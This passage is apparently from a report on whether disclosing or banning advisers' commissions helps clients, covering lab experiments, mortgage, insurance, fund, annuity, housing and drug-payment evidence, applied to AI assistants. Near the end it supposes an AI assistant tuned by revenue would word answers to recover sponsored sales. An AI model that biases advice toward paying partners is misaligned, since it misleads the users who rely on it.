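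Strategy alone could produce the exaggeration, even if the licensing theory is wrong. The exaggeration has also appeared in a different task. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had one person in each of 97 pairs advise the other on how many dots in a grid were filled in. The adviser knew the answer, 409, and earned $5 if the other person guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. On average, advice was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it. Guesses were 14 too high without disclosure and 100 too high with it, so people who had read the disclosure didn't, on average, discount the advice at all.

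Loewenstein worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent replication. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran their own coin-jar experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

### Trusting the advice less and following it more

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain used a task that required no guesswork to see what else disclosure does. They offered passers-by in Pittsburgh a choice of two lotteries, each decided by the roll of a die. Lottery A had plainly better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test had preferred it. The chooser could see every prize, so an adviser's recommendation added almost no information. The adviser, a stranger who watched the choice, won a prize only if the chooser picked lottery B.

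When choosers did not know about the adviser's conflict of interest, 42% picked B. When the adviser gave them a written statement disclosing it, 76% did. Yet these choosers reported less trust in the advice, and many said they would have felt uncomfortable turning it down. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the American word for a beggar, because once both people know that the adviser gains from B, the disclosure works like a request for a favour.

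Picking B cost the chooser only about $2.50 on average, because the two sets of six prizes differed by about $15 in total. In a second experiment, where picking B cost about $5, 75% still picked it after a disclosure, compared with 30% without one. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of a bad mortgage.

Sah and colleagues then changed how people learned about the conflict. When the adviser disclosed it, 77% picked B. When the experimenters disclosed it, 60% picked B if the adviser knew about the disclosure, and 43% did if the adviser didn't know. Trust was about the same in all three groups, which suggests that the information lowers trust while the personal encounter creates the pressure.

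Privacy also reduced the pressure but didn't remove it. When the adviser left before the decision, 42% of choosers picked B after a disclosure, compared with 12% without one. Other choosers decided in front of the adviser and could reconsider after the adviser had gone, a short version of the cooling-off period that many consumer laws provide. After a disclosure, 71% of them picked B at first and 41% stuck with it.

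Some of the pressure comes from fear of giving offence. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that people worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like accusing the adviser of bias. The worry arises whether the adviser chose to disclose the conflict or had to, and whether the conflict is large or small. It is weaker when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict.

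The lottery experiments do not confirm that disclosure worsens advice. In the first two, slightly more advisers recommended B when they had to disclose the conflict (88% compared with 77%, and 88% compared with 83%), but both differences could easily be due to chance. In the experiment with private decisions, slightly fewer did. Advisers could recommend only A or B, and most with a conflict recommended B even without disclosure, so they had little room to exaggerate. The coin-jar result may therefore apply mainly to advice that can be inflated by degrees, such as a price or how favorably a product is described.

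### Mortgage customers and the broker's pay

Disclosure can also confuse people who feel no pressure. The clearest evidence is *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004), a study by two economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. It tested a rule that HUD, the housing department, had proposed in 2002.

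Lenders often paid mortgage brokers extra for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate. A broker could keep this payment, called the yield spread premium, or pass it on to the borrower through lower fees. HUD feared that many brokers kept the payment without telling borrowers, so it wanted brokers to disclose it. Direct lenders, who can earn just as much from a higher rate, would not have had to disclose anything.

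Interviewers in eight shopping malls showed cost sheets for pairs of loans to 517 people, nearly all of whom had taken out a mortgage in the past three years or were shopping for one. Three groups saw sheets that disclosed the broker's premium, with different wording or layout for each group. Two comparison groups saw the same costs without the disclosure. The sheets identified the loans only by letters such as G and R, so participants didn't know which came from a broker.

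In one pair, both loans were for $150,000 at 5.75%, but the broker's loan had total settlement charges of $2,200 and the lender's had $2,500. With the disclosure, the broker's sheet showed an origination charge of $4,300 minus a premium of $3,100, leaving $1,200. The lender's sheet showed an origination charge of $1,500 and no premium. In the other pair, the two loans cost the same.

| Answer | Groups without the disclosure | Groups with the disclosure |
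|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the cheaper loan | About 90% | 63–72% |
| Would choose the cheaper loan | 85% and 94% | 60–70% |
| Would choose the dearer loan | 0% and 3% | 16–27% |
| Recognised that two equal loans cost the same | 95% and 99% | 49–57% |
| Equal loans: would choose the direct lender's | 3% and 7% | 46–57% |
| Equal loans: would choose the broker's | 1% and 7% | 5–17% |

Most people who chose the more expensive loan said it cost less, so they had misread the figures and were not punishing the broker. Even among people in the disclosure groups who felt very certain, only 73% identified the cheaper loan, compared with 90% of everyone in the comparison groups. When interviewers pointed to the disclosure and asked what it meant, only a quarter gave a fully correct answer. Moving the disclosure to a second page or rewording it reduced the bias against brokers somewhat, but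 the bias remained large.

Lacko and Pappalardo caution that mall shoppers are not a representative sample, and that their simplified forms made people more likely to notice the disclosure than real paperwork would. The broker's loan also always cost the same as or less than the other loan, so the experiment could detect harm from avoiding brokers but not any benefit. A borrower whose broker really had kept the premium might have gained from the same suspicion.

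The result still shows what can go wrong when only some sellers have to disclose. For example, a user who takes Shopify's label on a promoted product as a sign of a bad deal may pass over the cheapest running shoe. Telling people the total cost seems to work better. The FTC later reported that clearer forms tested by the same two economists significantly helped people recognise what a loan would cost.

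### Patients and their doctors

Patients who learn that a drug company pays their doctor may not draw the conclusion lawmakers expect. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain point out that some take the payment as a sign that the doctor is an expert on the company's drugs. Many people also accept that payments influence doctors in general but can't imagine that their own doctor is affected. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah add that a patient may find it harder to refuse a place in a drug trial after the doctor discloses a conflict of interest.

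Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, tested disclosure on real patients in a randomised trial published in 2021. About 1,900 patients took part, and some received a letter before their appointment disclosing their doctor's payments from industry. These patients knew more about the payments afterwards, but they trusted their doctors about as much as the others did and were no more likely to miss the appointment, contrary to what some doctors fear. The trial doesn't show whether the letters made patients judge prescriptions more carefully, which is the main purpose of disclosure.

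An adviser's bias can come from their specialty rather than from industry payments. Surgeons, for example, tend to favour surgery, and some tell their patients so. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) found that men with early prostate cancer were more likely to have surgery if their surgeon had disclosed this bias. The surgeons chose whether to disclose it, so those who did may have differed in other ways. But the study also included a laboratory experiment, in which the disclosure increased trust. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) treats this as a general risk, because a disclosure can make an adviser more persuasive by signalling expertise.

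### When disclosure helps

The advisers in the experiments above could not avoid the conflict. Many real advisers can refuse the money, and Sah and Loewenstein found that having this choice changes the result. They repeated the dot experiment with 101 new pairs and let each adviser choose to earn either $5 if the other person guessed within ten dots of the correct number, or $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high.

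Without disclosure, 63% of advisers chose the arrangement that rewarded a high guess, but only 33% did when they knew the guesser would learn of their choice. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, the share of correct guesses rose from 14% to 35%, and guessers' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73. Advisers who refused the conflict earned about half as much as those who accepted it, and most gave an ethical reason for refusing.

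Fewer advisers accepted a conflict of interest even when disclosure was voluntary. In a third experiment with 248 advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when nobody would find out, 16% when they had to disclose it, and 23% when they could choose whether to disclose it. The advisers who could choose knew that the experimenters would tell the other person if they said nothing. When an operator says nothing about its commissions, nobody tells the user.

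Professional norms may also help, because having to disclose a payment might remind a doctor of the duty to put the patient first and so lead to better advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments in which norms, sanctions or feedback offset the harm from disclosure. They doubt that these results carry over to medicine, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. This objection is reasonable, but the coin-jar experiments are artificial too, since an adviser paid to mislead an anonymous student has no patients or licence to lose.

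A second opinion helps clients judge how much to discount biased advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. According to Sah and Loewenstein, people rarely seek a second opinion, because it takes time, costs money and might insult the first adviser. A user can put the same question to a second AI assistant in a few seconds without offending anyone, but the comparison helps only if the second assistant isn't relying on the same commission-earning review sites.

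### Which of these effects need a human adviser

Moral licensing requires an adviser with a conscience or a reputation to protect. A language model might still reproduce the pattern because it learned from human writing, but none of these experiments tested that. The operator's employees can also feel licensed. For example, a product manager may find it easier to approve a ranking that more strongly favors products that pay commissions once the terms of service mention those commissions.

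An AI assistant can exaggerate strategically without having feelings. Suppose a new disclosure label cuts sales of a sponsored option from 10 to 8 per 100 conversations. An operator that selects models by revenue will then tend to choose one whose wording recovers the lost sales, and the label will have made the answers more biased.

People who struggle to ignore a number or misread a fee will do so whether a broker or an AI assistant supplied it. They may also take a commercial partnership as a sign of expertise. The social pressure to follow the advice should be weaker with an assistant, because users decide without a stranger watching and refusing doesn't deprive the model of a prize. An operator could restore some of that pressure by having the assistant mention that purchases keep the service free. Researchers have begun to test directly how "Sponsored" labels affect people who shop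 with a chatbot.

The most encouraging result is that disclosure leads advisers to refuse the money. That result depends on who can refuse it, which for an AI assistant is the operator. The advisers in the dot experiment gave up a few dollars, mostly for ethical reasons, while OpenAI would be giving up its whole advertising business.

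## What happened when commissions were disclosed or banned in finance and housing

The advisers in the laboratory experiments misled strangers for a few dollars. Insurance agents, brokers and estate agents earn their living from commissions, so they have more to lose when the rules on commissions change. Regulators in several countries have changed these rules since 2009, and economists have measured some of the results.

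### Telling an effect from a trend

Suppose a country bans commissions on investment funds, and its average fund charge falls from 1.5% to 1.2% over the next three years. If charges fell from 1.5% to 1.3% over the same period in a neighbouring country that kept commissions, most of the first country's fall would probably have happened without the ban. The ban's effect would then be nearer 0.1 percentage points than the 0.3 points found by simply comparing charges before and after it.

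A natural experiment is a change in law or policy that lets researchers compare those affected with those not affected. In 2013, for example, Israel limited advisers' commissions by different amounts for different types of fund. *Regulating commission-based financial advice* uses those differences to estimate how commissions affect fund charges and investors' choices. The method works only if outcomes in both groups would have changed in the same way without the new rule. The estimates are unreliable if a tax reform or scandal affects only one group at the same time, or if firms change their behaviour before the law takes effect.

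An audit by trained shoppers gives researchers more control. They send shoppers posing as customers to advisers, and decide at random which memorised script each adviser hears. If shoppers who mention a rival are recommended a different product, and the difference is too large to be chance, the mention caused it. But audits don't show what real customers go on to buy, and the researchers have to know which recommendation is right. In a study for the European Commission based on 1,200 mystery shoppers in 27 countries, almost 60% of the advice was judged unsuitable. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, object that the study counted shares and funds as too risky, although standard theory recommends holding some shares.

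### Indian insurance agents

Anagol and colleagues ran their own audits in the life insurance market, where the right recommendation is unusually clear. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole-life insurance also builds up savings, but its premiums are far higher. One whole-life policy from India's state-owned Life Insurance Corporation cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, while a term policy with the same initial cover cost 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years. A customer who bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8% would have had more cover every year and, after 25 years, savings worth 50% more than the whole-life policy.

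The agent earns much more from selling the whole-life policy. One bank that sold insurance paid commissions of up to 35% of the first year's premium on policies with savings and up to 25% on term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees in the first year from the whole-life policy and about 690 from the term policy.

In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent recommended a policy with savings. Shoppers then began saying that they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank, but still only 9% of agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, agents recommended only whole life to 74% of the shoppers who needed term insurance, and only term insurance to 5%.

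Pressure on the agents helped a little. Some shoppers asked for cheap cover but said they had heard that whole life might suit them. When they said they had heard this from another agent rather than a friend, the agent they were talking to was about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in the recommendation. The increase was about as large when shoppers showed some knowledge of insurance. But agents mostly recommended term insurance in addition to whole life instead of replacing it, which is little use to someone who wants cheap cover.

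In the 2017 version of the study, Anagol and colleagues added a survey of agents and concluded that the agents' limited knowledge of the products contributed to this alongside commission. The official study guide for new agents taught that nothing else could replicate whole-life insurance.

On 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, which resemble whole life insurance but invest the savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose total charges, so the only new information for customers was how much of those charges went to the agent. The rule is therefore a good test of disclosing a conflict of interest rather than a price.

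Shoppers asked agents about unit-linked policies shortly before and after that date. Agents recommended the policies in 80% to 90% of visits before the rule and in 40% to 65% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the visits, Anagol and colleagues estimated a fall of 19 percentage points. Nearly all of the lost recommendations shifted to ordinary whole-life policies, whose high commissions agents still did not have to disclose. Agents recommended term insurance no more often than before.

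The drop came as soon as the rule took effect, so a gradual trend is unlikely to explain it. But there was no group of agents unaffected by the rule for comparison. More of the later visits also happened to be to agents for state-owned insurers, and the effect was statistically clear only among those agents.

These agents evidently expected disclosure to lose them sales, since they avoided the unit-linked policy whether or not the shopper asked about commission. In the dot experiment, advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest often did so once they had to disclose it. The Indian agents kept the conflict and avoided the disclosure, because another product paid well without requiring it. If a law required assistants to disclose commissions on sales but not fees for a better place in a catalogue, operators could avoid disclosure in the same way by charging those fees instead.

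In August 2009, India's fund regulator had also banned entry loads, upfront fees that had mainly paid brokers' commissions. Unit-linked insurance, which also invests in shares, could still pay commission, so sellers had a reason to switch customers from funds to insurance. Anagol and colleagues cite a 2011 press report that fund companies were struggling to attract ordinary investors. This before-and-after observation comes from the years around a financial crisis, so it can't show how much the ban contributed. The insurance was often poor value. Halan and Sane (2017) cite an estimate that mis-sold insurance with a savings element cost Indian customers about $28 billion between 2004 and 2011.

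### Britain after the ban

Britain banned commission on new investment advice at the end of 2012. Two years later, the consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the results for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Advisers were selling fewer of the products that used to pay high commissions and more of those that had paid little or none, according to the FCA's *Early indications that reforms of financial advice are working*. The FCA took this as a sign that commission no longer drove recommendations.

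This is the best of the official evidence, because a general rise or fall in investing would not have affected products differently according to the commission they used to pay. It still isn't conclusive, because cheap index funds, which track a market and seldom paid commission, were also gaining customers in countries without a ban.

The evidence on cost is weaker. Fund and platform charges broadly fell in those two years, but advisers' own charges did not. The accountants Grant Thornton estimated that the total yearly cost of buying advice and funds from a single mass-market company fell from 2.86% in December 2012 to 2.56% a few years later, a saving of £300 a year on £100,000 (Fedorova, *Retail investment fees in UK remain above 2.5% a year*). *Fund Fees Drop 20% But Investors Still Flock to Passives* (Beard, 2018) reports a larger fall for the funds alone.

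Part of any fall in fund charges after a ban comes from removing the commission from the charge, which doesn't by itself save clients money. Fund B, in the earlier example, charged 1.25% a year and passed 0.75% on to the firm that recommended it. After a ban, its charge might fall by 60%, to 0.5%, while the client paid the adviser the other 0.75% directly and saved nothing. The trade magazine Funds Europe cites research that found lower fees on the new "clean" share classes, from which companies had removed the commission, but those fees would be lower even if clients paid as much as before in total. Whether clients gained depends on the total cost, and the Grant Thornton figures show a trend with no comparison country.

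The ban also didn't create much competition over the price of advice. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that advisers charged an average of 2.4% of the sum invested at the start and 0.8% a year afterwards, on top of 1.1% a year for the investments. More than 80% of ongoing services cost exactly 0.5%, 0.75% or 1% a year, and the more expensive ones weren't noticeably different. Many clients didn't know what they were paying. Firms that offered both one-off and ongoing advice put over 90% of new clients on ongoing advice, and the FCA worried that some were paying for a service they didn't need. The ban removed the incentive to recommend whichever fund paid advisers the most, but they still had an incentive to sell more advice.

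Pension transfers show how such an incentive can affect advice, because advisers could often charge only if the client gave up a guaranteed pension. When the FCA checked files from the busiest firms, it found suitable advice in as few as 47% of them in one year. The share reached 60% in 2018, when another 17% appeared unsuitable and the rest lacked enough information to judge. The FCA had picked firms it suspected, so these figures overstate the problem across the market. In a broader review of investment advice in 2016, it judged 93% of cases suitable.

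### Fund platforms and their "best buy" lists

The British evidence closest to the case of AI assistants comes from fund platforms, websites that publish lists of recommended funds, which investors read without talking to an adviser. Fund companies shared their commission with the platforms until the regulator stopped it. *Best buys and own brands*, by Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, found that the lists favoured the platforms' own funds and funds that gave the platform a larger share of the commission. Investors discounted recommendations of a platform's own funds, which they could recognise by name, but not recommendations of funds that paid the platform more, because they couldn't see the payments.

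The ban on sharing commission then served as a natural experiment. The ban lowered costs and made the platforms' recommendations a better guide to which funds were good, according to a later abstract that The Evidence-Based Investor reproduces. This is stronger evidence for a ban than the official trends because the researchers linked these changes to the payments.

The biased lists were still useful. In an earlier version of their paper, Cookson and colleagues found that the lists were also more likely to include cheap funds, and that listed funds did better overall than unlisted ones. Listed funds that paid the platform more did no worse than other listed funds. Payment therefore seems to have affected the choice between reasonable funds more often than it put bad ones on the list, much as in the close calls in Inderst and Ottaviani's model.

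### The Netherlands and Australia

BVI, the German fund industry's association, concludes in *Effects of inducement bans* (2023) that investors gained nothing from the Dutch and British bans. It estimates that the two bans together raised households' returns by only 0.04% a quarter, which could easily be due to chance. It also estimates that households put €84 less per person into funds each quarter, a statistically significant difference.

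BVI's members would lose from a European ban, but a more basic weakness of its study is that it measures the returns of all households, including those that never paid commission. Suppose a ban saves advised clients 0.3% a year, and they own a third of all household investments. The average return would then rise by 0.025% a quarter, less than the 0.04% that BVI couldn't tell from chance, so the study could have missed a worthwhile gain. It also covers only two countries, so other changes there, such as Britain's decision to let people draw on their pensions more freely from 2015, could look like effects of the ban. And people who put less into funds may have saved the money in some other way.

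In 2020, the FCA found that Dutch savers were more confident about investing for themselves, helped by apps and online tools, so a lack of advice was less likely to harm them. In Australia, it saw signs that unclear pricing had let advisers charge high fees and that later rules had made charges more transparent. Neither finding measures the effect of a ban. Dutch savers, for example, may have been just as confident before the 2013 ban. After Australia's ban, most client money at firms that both gave advice and ran funds still went into related products.

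### Stricter duties for people who sell annuities

American regulators have mostly left commissions in place and tried to make advisers put clients first. The best evidence on this approach comes from variable annuities, retirement products in which an insurer invests the customer's money and usually offers a guarantee, such as an income for life. Americans hold over $2 trillion in them. Egan, Ge and Tang report in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that insurers pay brokers commissions ranging from zero to more than 10% of the customer's investment, and that brokers earn more for selling worse annuities, which have higher expenses and draw more complaints. They estimate that sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

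In April 2015 the Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they dealt with retirement accounts. It issued the final rule a year later, but the Trump administration began to undermine it before it took effect, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. The proposal alone changed the market. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016, sales of variable annuities fell 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion, and sales of those with high expenses fell 52%, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*.

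Falling demand for annuities in general can't explain why sales of the expensive ones fell so much more. Egan and colleagues also found that sales became more sensitive to expenses. Insurers responded by offering relatively more low-expense annuities, according to the 2020 working paper, which estimates that investors gained overall under conservative assumptions. Because firms acted before they had to, a study that compared the years before and after 2017 would have missed most of the effect. Brokerages in 2015 had reason to think the rule would come into force, however, so other proposals may not prompt the same early response.

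Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, studied existing fiduciary duties. Only some American states impose a fiduciary duty on brokers, but registered investment advisers owe one in every state. Comparing advisers across states therefore shows how the states differ for reasons unrelated to the duty. The study used annuity sales from 2013 to 2015 at one of the five largest companies in the market, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Do fiduciary rules work or do they backfire*.

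In their 2019 working paper, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the stricter duty improved the advice but cut the entry of affected firms by 16%. The duty might deter firms by adding legal and paperwork costs that are the same however good a firm's advice is, which would drive out good and bad firms alike. It might also make bad advice more expensive to give, which would mostly drive out bad advice. The researchers found evidence of both.

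In simulations, making the duty even stricter continued to improve the advice. This fits Inderst and Ottaviani's model, in which a duty raises w, the value an adviser places on a suitable sale, and so reduces the influence of any given commission. But both annuity studies concern a product whose expenses anyone can look up. A duty is harder to enforce when nobody can say which laptop or hotel was best for the customer.

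### Do poorer clients lose advice?

The main objection to bans is that people with little money won't or can't pay a fee, so they go without advice. Ring (2016), in *The retail distribution review*, credits the British reform with reducing commission bias but finds that it left needs unmet.

The cost of advice makes the objection plausible. Firms told the FCA that taking on a new client cost about £1,000, mostly for gathering information about the client's finances. At the average initial charge of 2.4%, a client would have to invest about £42,000 for the firm to recover that cost.

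| Client invests | Initial fee at 2.4% | Left after £1,000 in costs |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £240 | −£760 |
| £25,000 | £600 | −£400 |
| £50,000 | £1,200 | £200 |
| £150,000 | £3,600 | £2,600 |

The average advised client had over £150,000, and 40% of firms set a formal minimum for new clients. Among people with more than £250,000 to invest, 38% had taken regulated advice in the past year, compared with 17% of everyone with more than £10,000. Of the people without an adviser who were willing to pay for one, most would pay no more than £250. 8.4 million adults with at least £10,000 had received no professional help with investing in the past year.

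These figures don't show that the ban caused the gap. The FCA's survey began in 2017, so it has no figure from before the ban. Between 2017 and 2020, the share of adults taking advice rose from 6% to 8%. Britain had about 35,000 advisers in 2012 and 36,400 in 2019. When the FCA asked people who might need advice why they hadn't taken any, about two-thirds said they didn't need it, and only about 15% mentioned trouble finding or choosing an adviser. Some of those who said they didn't need advice were probably wrong, since many held all their savings in cash, but they would not necessarily have seen an adviser if commissions had still been allowed. In 2014, the FCA found that only a small group of people with less to invest might struggle to find an adviser.

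Another reply is that losing bad advice does clients little harm. *The case for banning commissions* (2019), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites mystery shopping in which recommendations often didn't match the client's needs. The Indian audits support this reply most strongly, because a customer who wanted cheap cover would have done better to ignore nearly every agent. The reply is less convincing where sellers on commission get people to do something useful that they would otherwise put off. Anagol and colleagues accept that agents may get people to buy insurance they need, an effect their audits could not measure.

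Boehm models the benefits and harms of banning commissions in a market for annuities. In the model, a ban ends biased advice, but some retirees then have to choose alone. Annuities also become more expensive, because more of the remaining buyers expect to live a long time and so cost insurers more. These losses roughly cancel out the gain from ending biased advice. That result depends on retirees having no cheap source of advice after the ban.

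Automated services in Britain offered a cheaper option, charging about 0.8% a year in total, compared with 1.9% for a human adviser and the investments. Only 1.3% of adults used them in the year before the FCA's survey, and many people told its researchers that they wanted to talk to a person or distrusted algorithms. The FCA collected those answers before ChatGPT existed. AI assistants now answer such questions for more than a billion people, at little cost per person, so the £1,000 problem hardly applies to them. A ban on referral fees could still leave poorer users worse off if operators responded by charging a subscription for their better models.

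### Homes that pay the buyer's agent less

American home sellers have traditionally offered a share of the price to the agent who brings the buyer. On a $400,000 home, that agent earns $10,000 if the seller offers 2.5% and $8,000 if the seller offers 2%. Agents may therefore never tell buyers about homes with the lower commission.

Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes that offered buyers' agents a lower commission were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to do so. The researchers concluded that the cause was steering by buyers' agents, after testing whether sellers who offered less were in less of a hurry or had lazier agents. No law changed during the study, so this wasn't a natural experiment.

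Steering also protected commissions from competition, because agents could punish a lower commission by not showing the home. According to the working paper, agents and firms with large market shares bought disproportionately few low-commission homes, so a seller who offered less lost access to many buyers. Barwick and colleagues also found that new brokerages that charged less grew more slowly than similar ones that charged more.

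Section 8 of RESPA doesn't prevent this, because it lets real estate agents split commissions with each other. The Massachusetts study therefore can't show how the Act has affected the price of title insurance or mortgages. That effect is difficult to measure because Congress applied the ban to the whole country, leaving no states without it for comparison. If prices fell after 1974, the fall could have had other causes.

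In 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the main trade body for American estate agents, settled lawsuits over these commissions. Since August of that year, agents have been barred from advertising what a seller will pay the buyer's agent in the shared databases they use to find homes, although sellers can still offer this payment elsewhere. Buyers must sign an agreement with their agent before touring a home together, and the agent can't collect more than the agreed amount from anyone.

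The limit on pay reduces steering more than the rule on advertising does. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay an agent 2.5%. If a seller offers 3%, the agent can keep only 2.5%. If a seller offers 2%, the buyer owes the other 0.5%. The agent therefore earns the same from either home. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, this removes the bias without removing the commission, because only the difference between payments distorts the choice.

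Average commission rates can't show whether the settlement has worked, since they could stay the same even if steering disappeared. Researchers would have to check whether homes still sell more slowly when sellers offer buyers' agents less. Even then, it would be harder than in Massachusetts to tell whether steering was the cause, because buyers now have their own reason to avoid a home that leaves them owing their agent $2,000.

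## What happened when drug-company payments to doctors were published or restricted

American drug companies are not allowed to pay a doctor for each prescription, but they can buy the doctor lunch while a sales representative talks about a drug. The public Open Payments database lists most such payments, and Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, publishes what individual doctors prescribe to its patients. With both sets of records, researchers have much more detailed evidence on paid advice in medicine than in finance or housing.

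### Sponsored meals and prescriptions

DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016), matched the first payment records, from August to December 2013, with 279,669 doctors' Medicare prescriptions for that year. They looked at four promoted drugs: a statin for cholesterol, two blood pressure drugs and an antidepressant. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

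Doctors who accepted a single meal were more likely to choose the promoted drug over others of its type. The odds were 18% higher for the statin, 52% and 70% higher for the two blood pressure drugs, and 118% higher for the antidepressant, desvenlafaxine. The last increase is small in absolute terms because desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6% of prescriptions for antidepressants of its type, and raising the odds by 118% would bring that share to about 1.3%.

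A team led by Aaron Mitchell, a cancer doctor, reviewed 36 studies of payments and prescribing, and Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties* summarises the results. In 30 of the studies, every analysis linked payments to more prescribing. The other six found a link in some analyses but not in others. However, the reviewers judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias, and if studies share a flaw, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

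One flaw is that a doctor who ate a sponsored lunch in November 2013 had already written most of that year's prescriptions. A more serious flaw is that companies choose which doctors to feed. Suppose half of 100 doctors like a drug and prescribe it to 20% of their patients, while the other half prescribe it to 10%. A representative buys lunch for 40 doctors in the first group and 10 in the second, and the lunches have no effect on what they prescribe. The doctors who got lunch will still average 18%, and the others 12%.

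Sales representatives have good reason to choose doctors who are already likely to prescribe their drug. According to the review *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, Sondergaard and colleagues found that general practitioners favoured a drug more after a first sales visit, but warned that representatives might have picked the practices most likely to adopt it. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* accepts that companies may target doctors who already prescribe expensive drugs, but argues that gifts would still help to maintain the habit. That doesn't follow, because these doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs without gifts, in which case banning gifts would not change what they prescribe.

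### The same doctor, paid and unpaid

Looking at changes in prescribing removes part of this problem. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compared 102,590 doctors, matched so that the paid and unpaid groups were similar. Doctors who received payments connected with long-acting insulin in 2016 had 58 more Medicare claims for it in 2017 than the others, but this difference had grown by only 2.4 claims since 2016. Earlier payments may have created the difference that already existed in 2016, or companies may have paid doctors who already prescribed a lot of insulin.

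Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, compared how each cancer doctor treated patients when paid and when unpaid. A doctor counted as paid for any patient diagnosed within a year after the doctor received a payment for the drug, and as unpaid for other patients. The doctor's specialty, type of hospital and any lasting preference for new drugs are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference in treatment.

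The researchers chose drugs that the patients probably shouldn't have received. Denosumab strengthens bones, but guidelines advise against it at the stage of prostate cancer these men had. Growth factors prevent infections during chemotherapy, but are unnecessary when the risk of infection is low. Nab-paclitaxel costs far more than ordinary paclitaxel and works no better in breast or lung cancer. Patients in the fourth group could have received a generic drug or a close copy instead of the brand-name drug. Among doctors who were paid, the median total received in the previous year was between $60 and $156, depending on the drug.

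| Drug | Use by unpaid doctors | Use by paid doctors | Difference, adjusted for patients | Difference for the same doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab | 31.4% | 49.5% | +17.5 points | +7.4 points |
| Growth factors | 26.6% | 32.1% | +5.8 points | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Nab-paclitaxel | 7.3% | 15.1% | +7.6 points | +1.7 points |
| Brand instead of a cheaper copy | 88.3% | 83.5% | −4.6 points | +1.2 points (could be chance) |

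When doctors are compared with themselves, the difference shrinks by more than half for denosumab and nearly disappears for growth factors. Simple comparisons therefore seem to greatly overstate the influence of a recent payment. The remaining 7.4-point difference for denosumab still matters to patients. If it is a real effect, payments led to denosumab for about 220 of the 2,962 men whose doctors had received them, and the drug can cause a fatal loss of calcium.

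Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same-doctor figures may be too low. A doctor won over by lunches five years ago would prescribe the drug in both periods and show no difference. The figures could also be too high, since a doctor's growing interest in a drug may lead them both to attend the company's dinner and to prescribe more of the drug. Payments probably influence some prescribing, but this method can't show how much.

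### What publication did to the payments

Companies reported a record $14.67 billion for 2025, up from about $13.2 billion in 2024, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025. What does that mean?* (2026). PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026) divides the total into $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership stakes held by doctors and their close relatives, and $3.92 billion in general payments, such as meals, consulting fees and speaking fees. The records cover 667,898 doctors. General payments rose 18% from 2024, when they were $3.33 billion according to CMS (2025), which runs the Open Payments database.

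Payments have clearly continued through more than a decade of publication, though they might have grown faster without it. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, compared Massachusetts and Minnesota with neighbouring states, because both already had disclosure laws and should have changed less when the federal law took effect. They followed meals and travel paid for by four large companies from 2012 to 2019. In an average neighbouring state, the number of doctors accepting meals fell by nearly 890 a year relative to Massachusetts or Minnesota. Spending on meals also fell, although the drop in the states around Massachusetts could be due to chance. The researchers found no clear effect on travel.

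These estimates probably understate the effect of fully publishing payments that had been secret, because the four companies were already disclosing payments under settlements with the government. The study also left out fees for consulting and talks, which tend to be larger than payments for meals. A company that cut lunches and raised speaking fees would therefore appear in the study to have reduced its payments.

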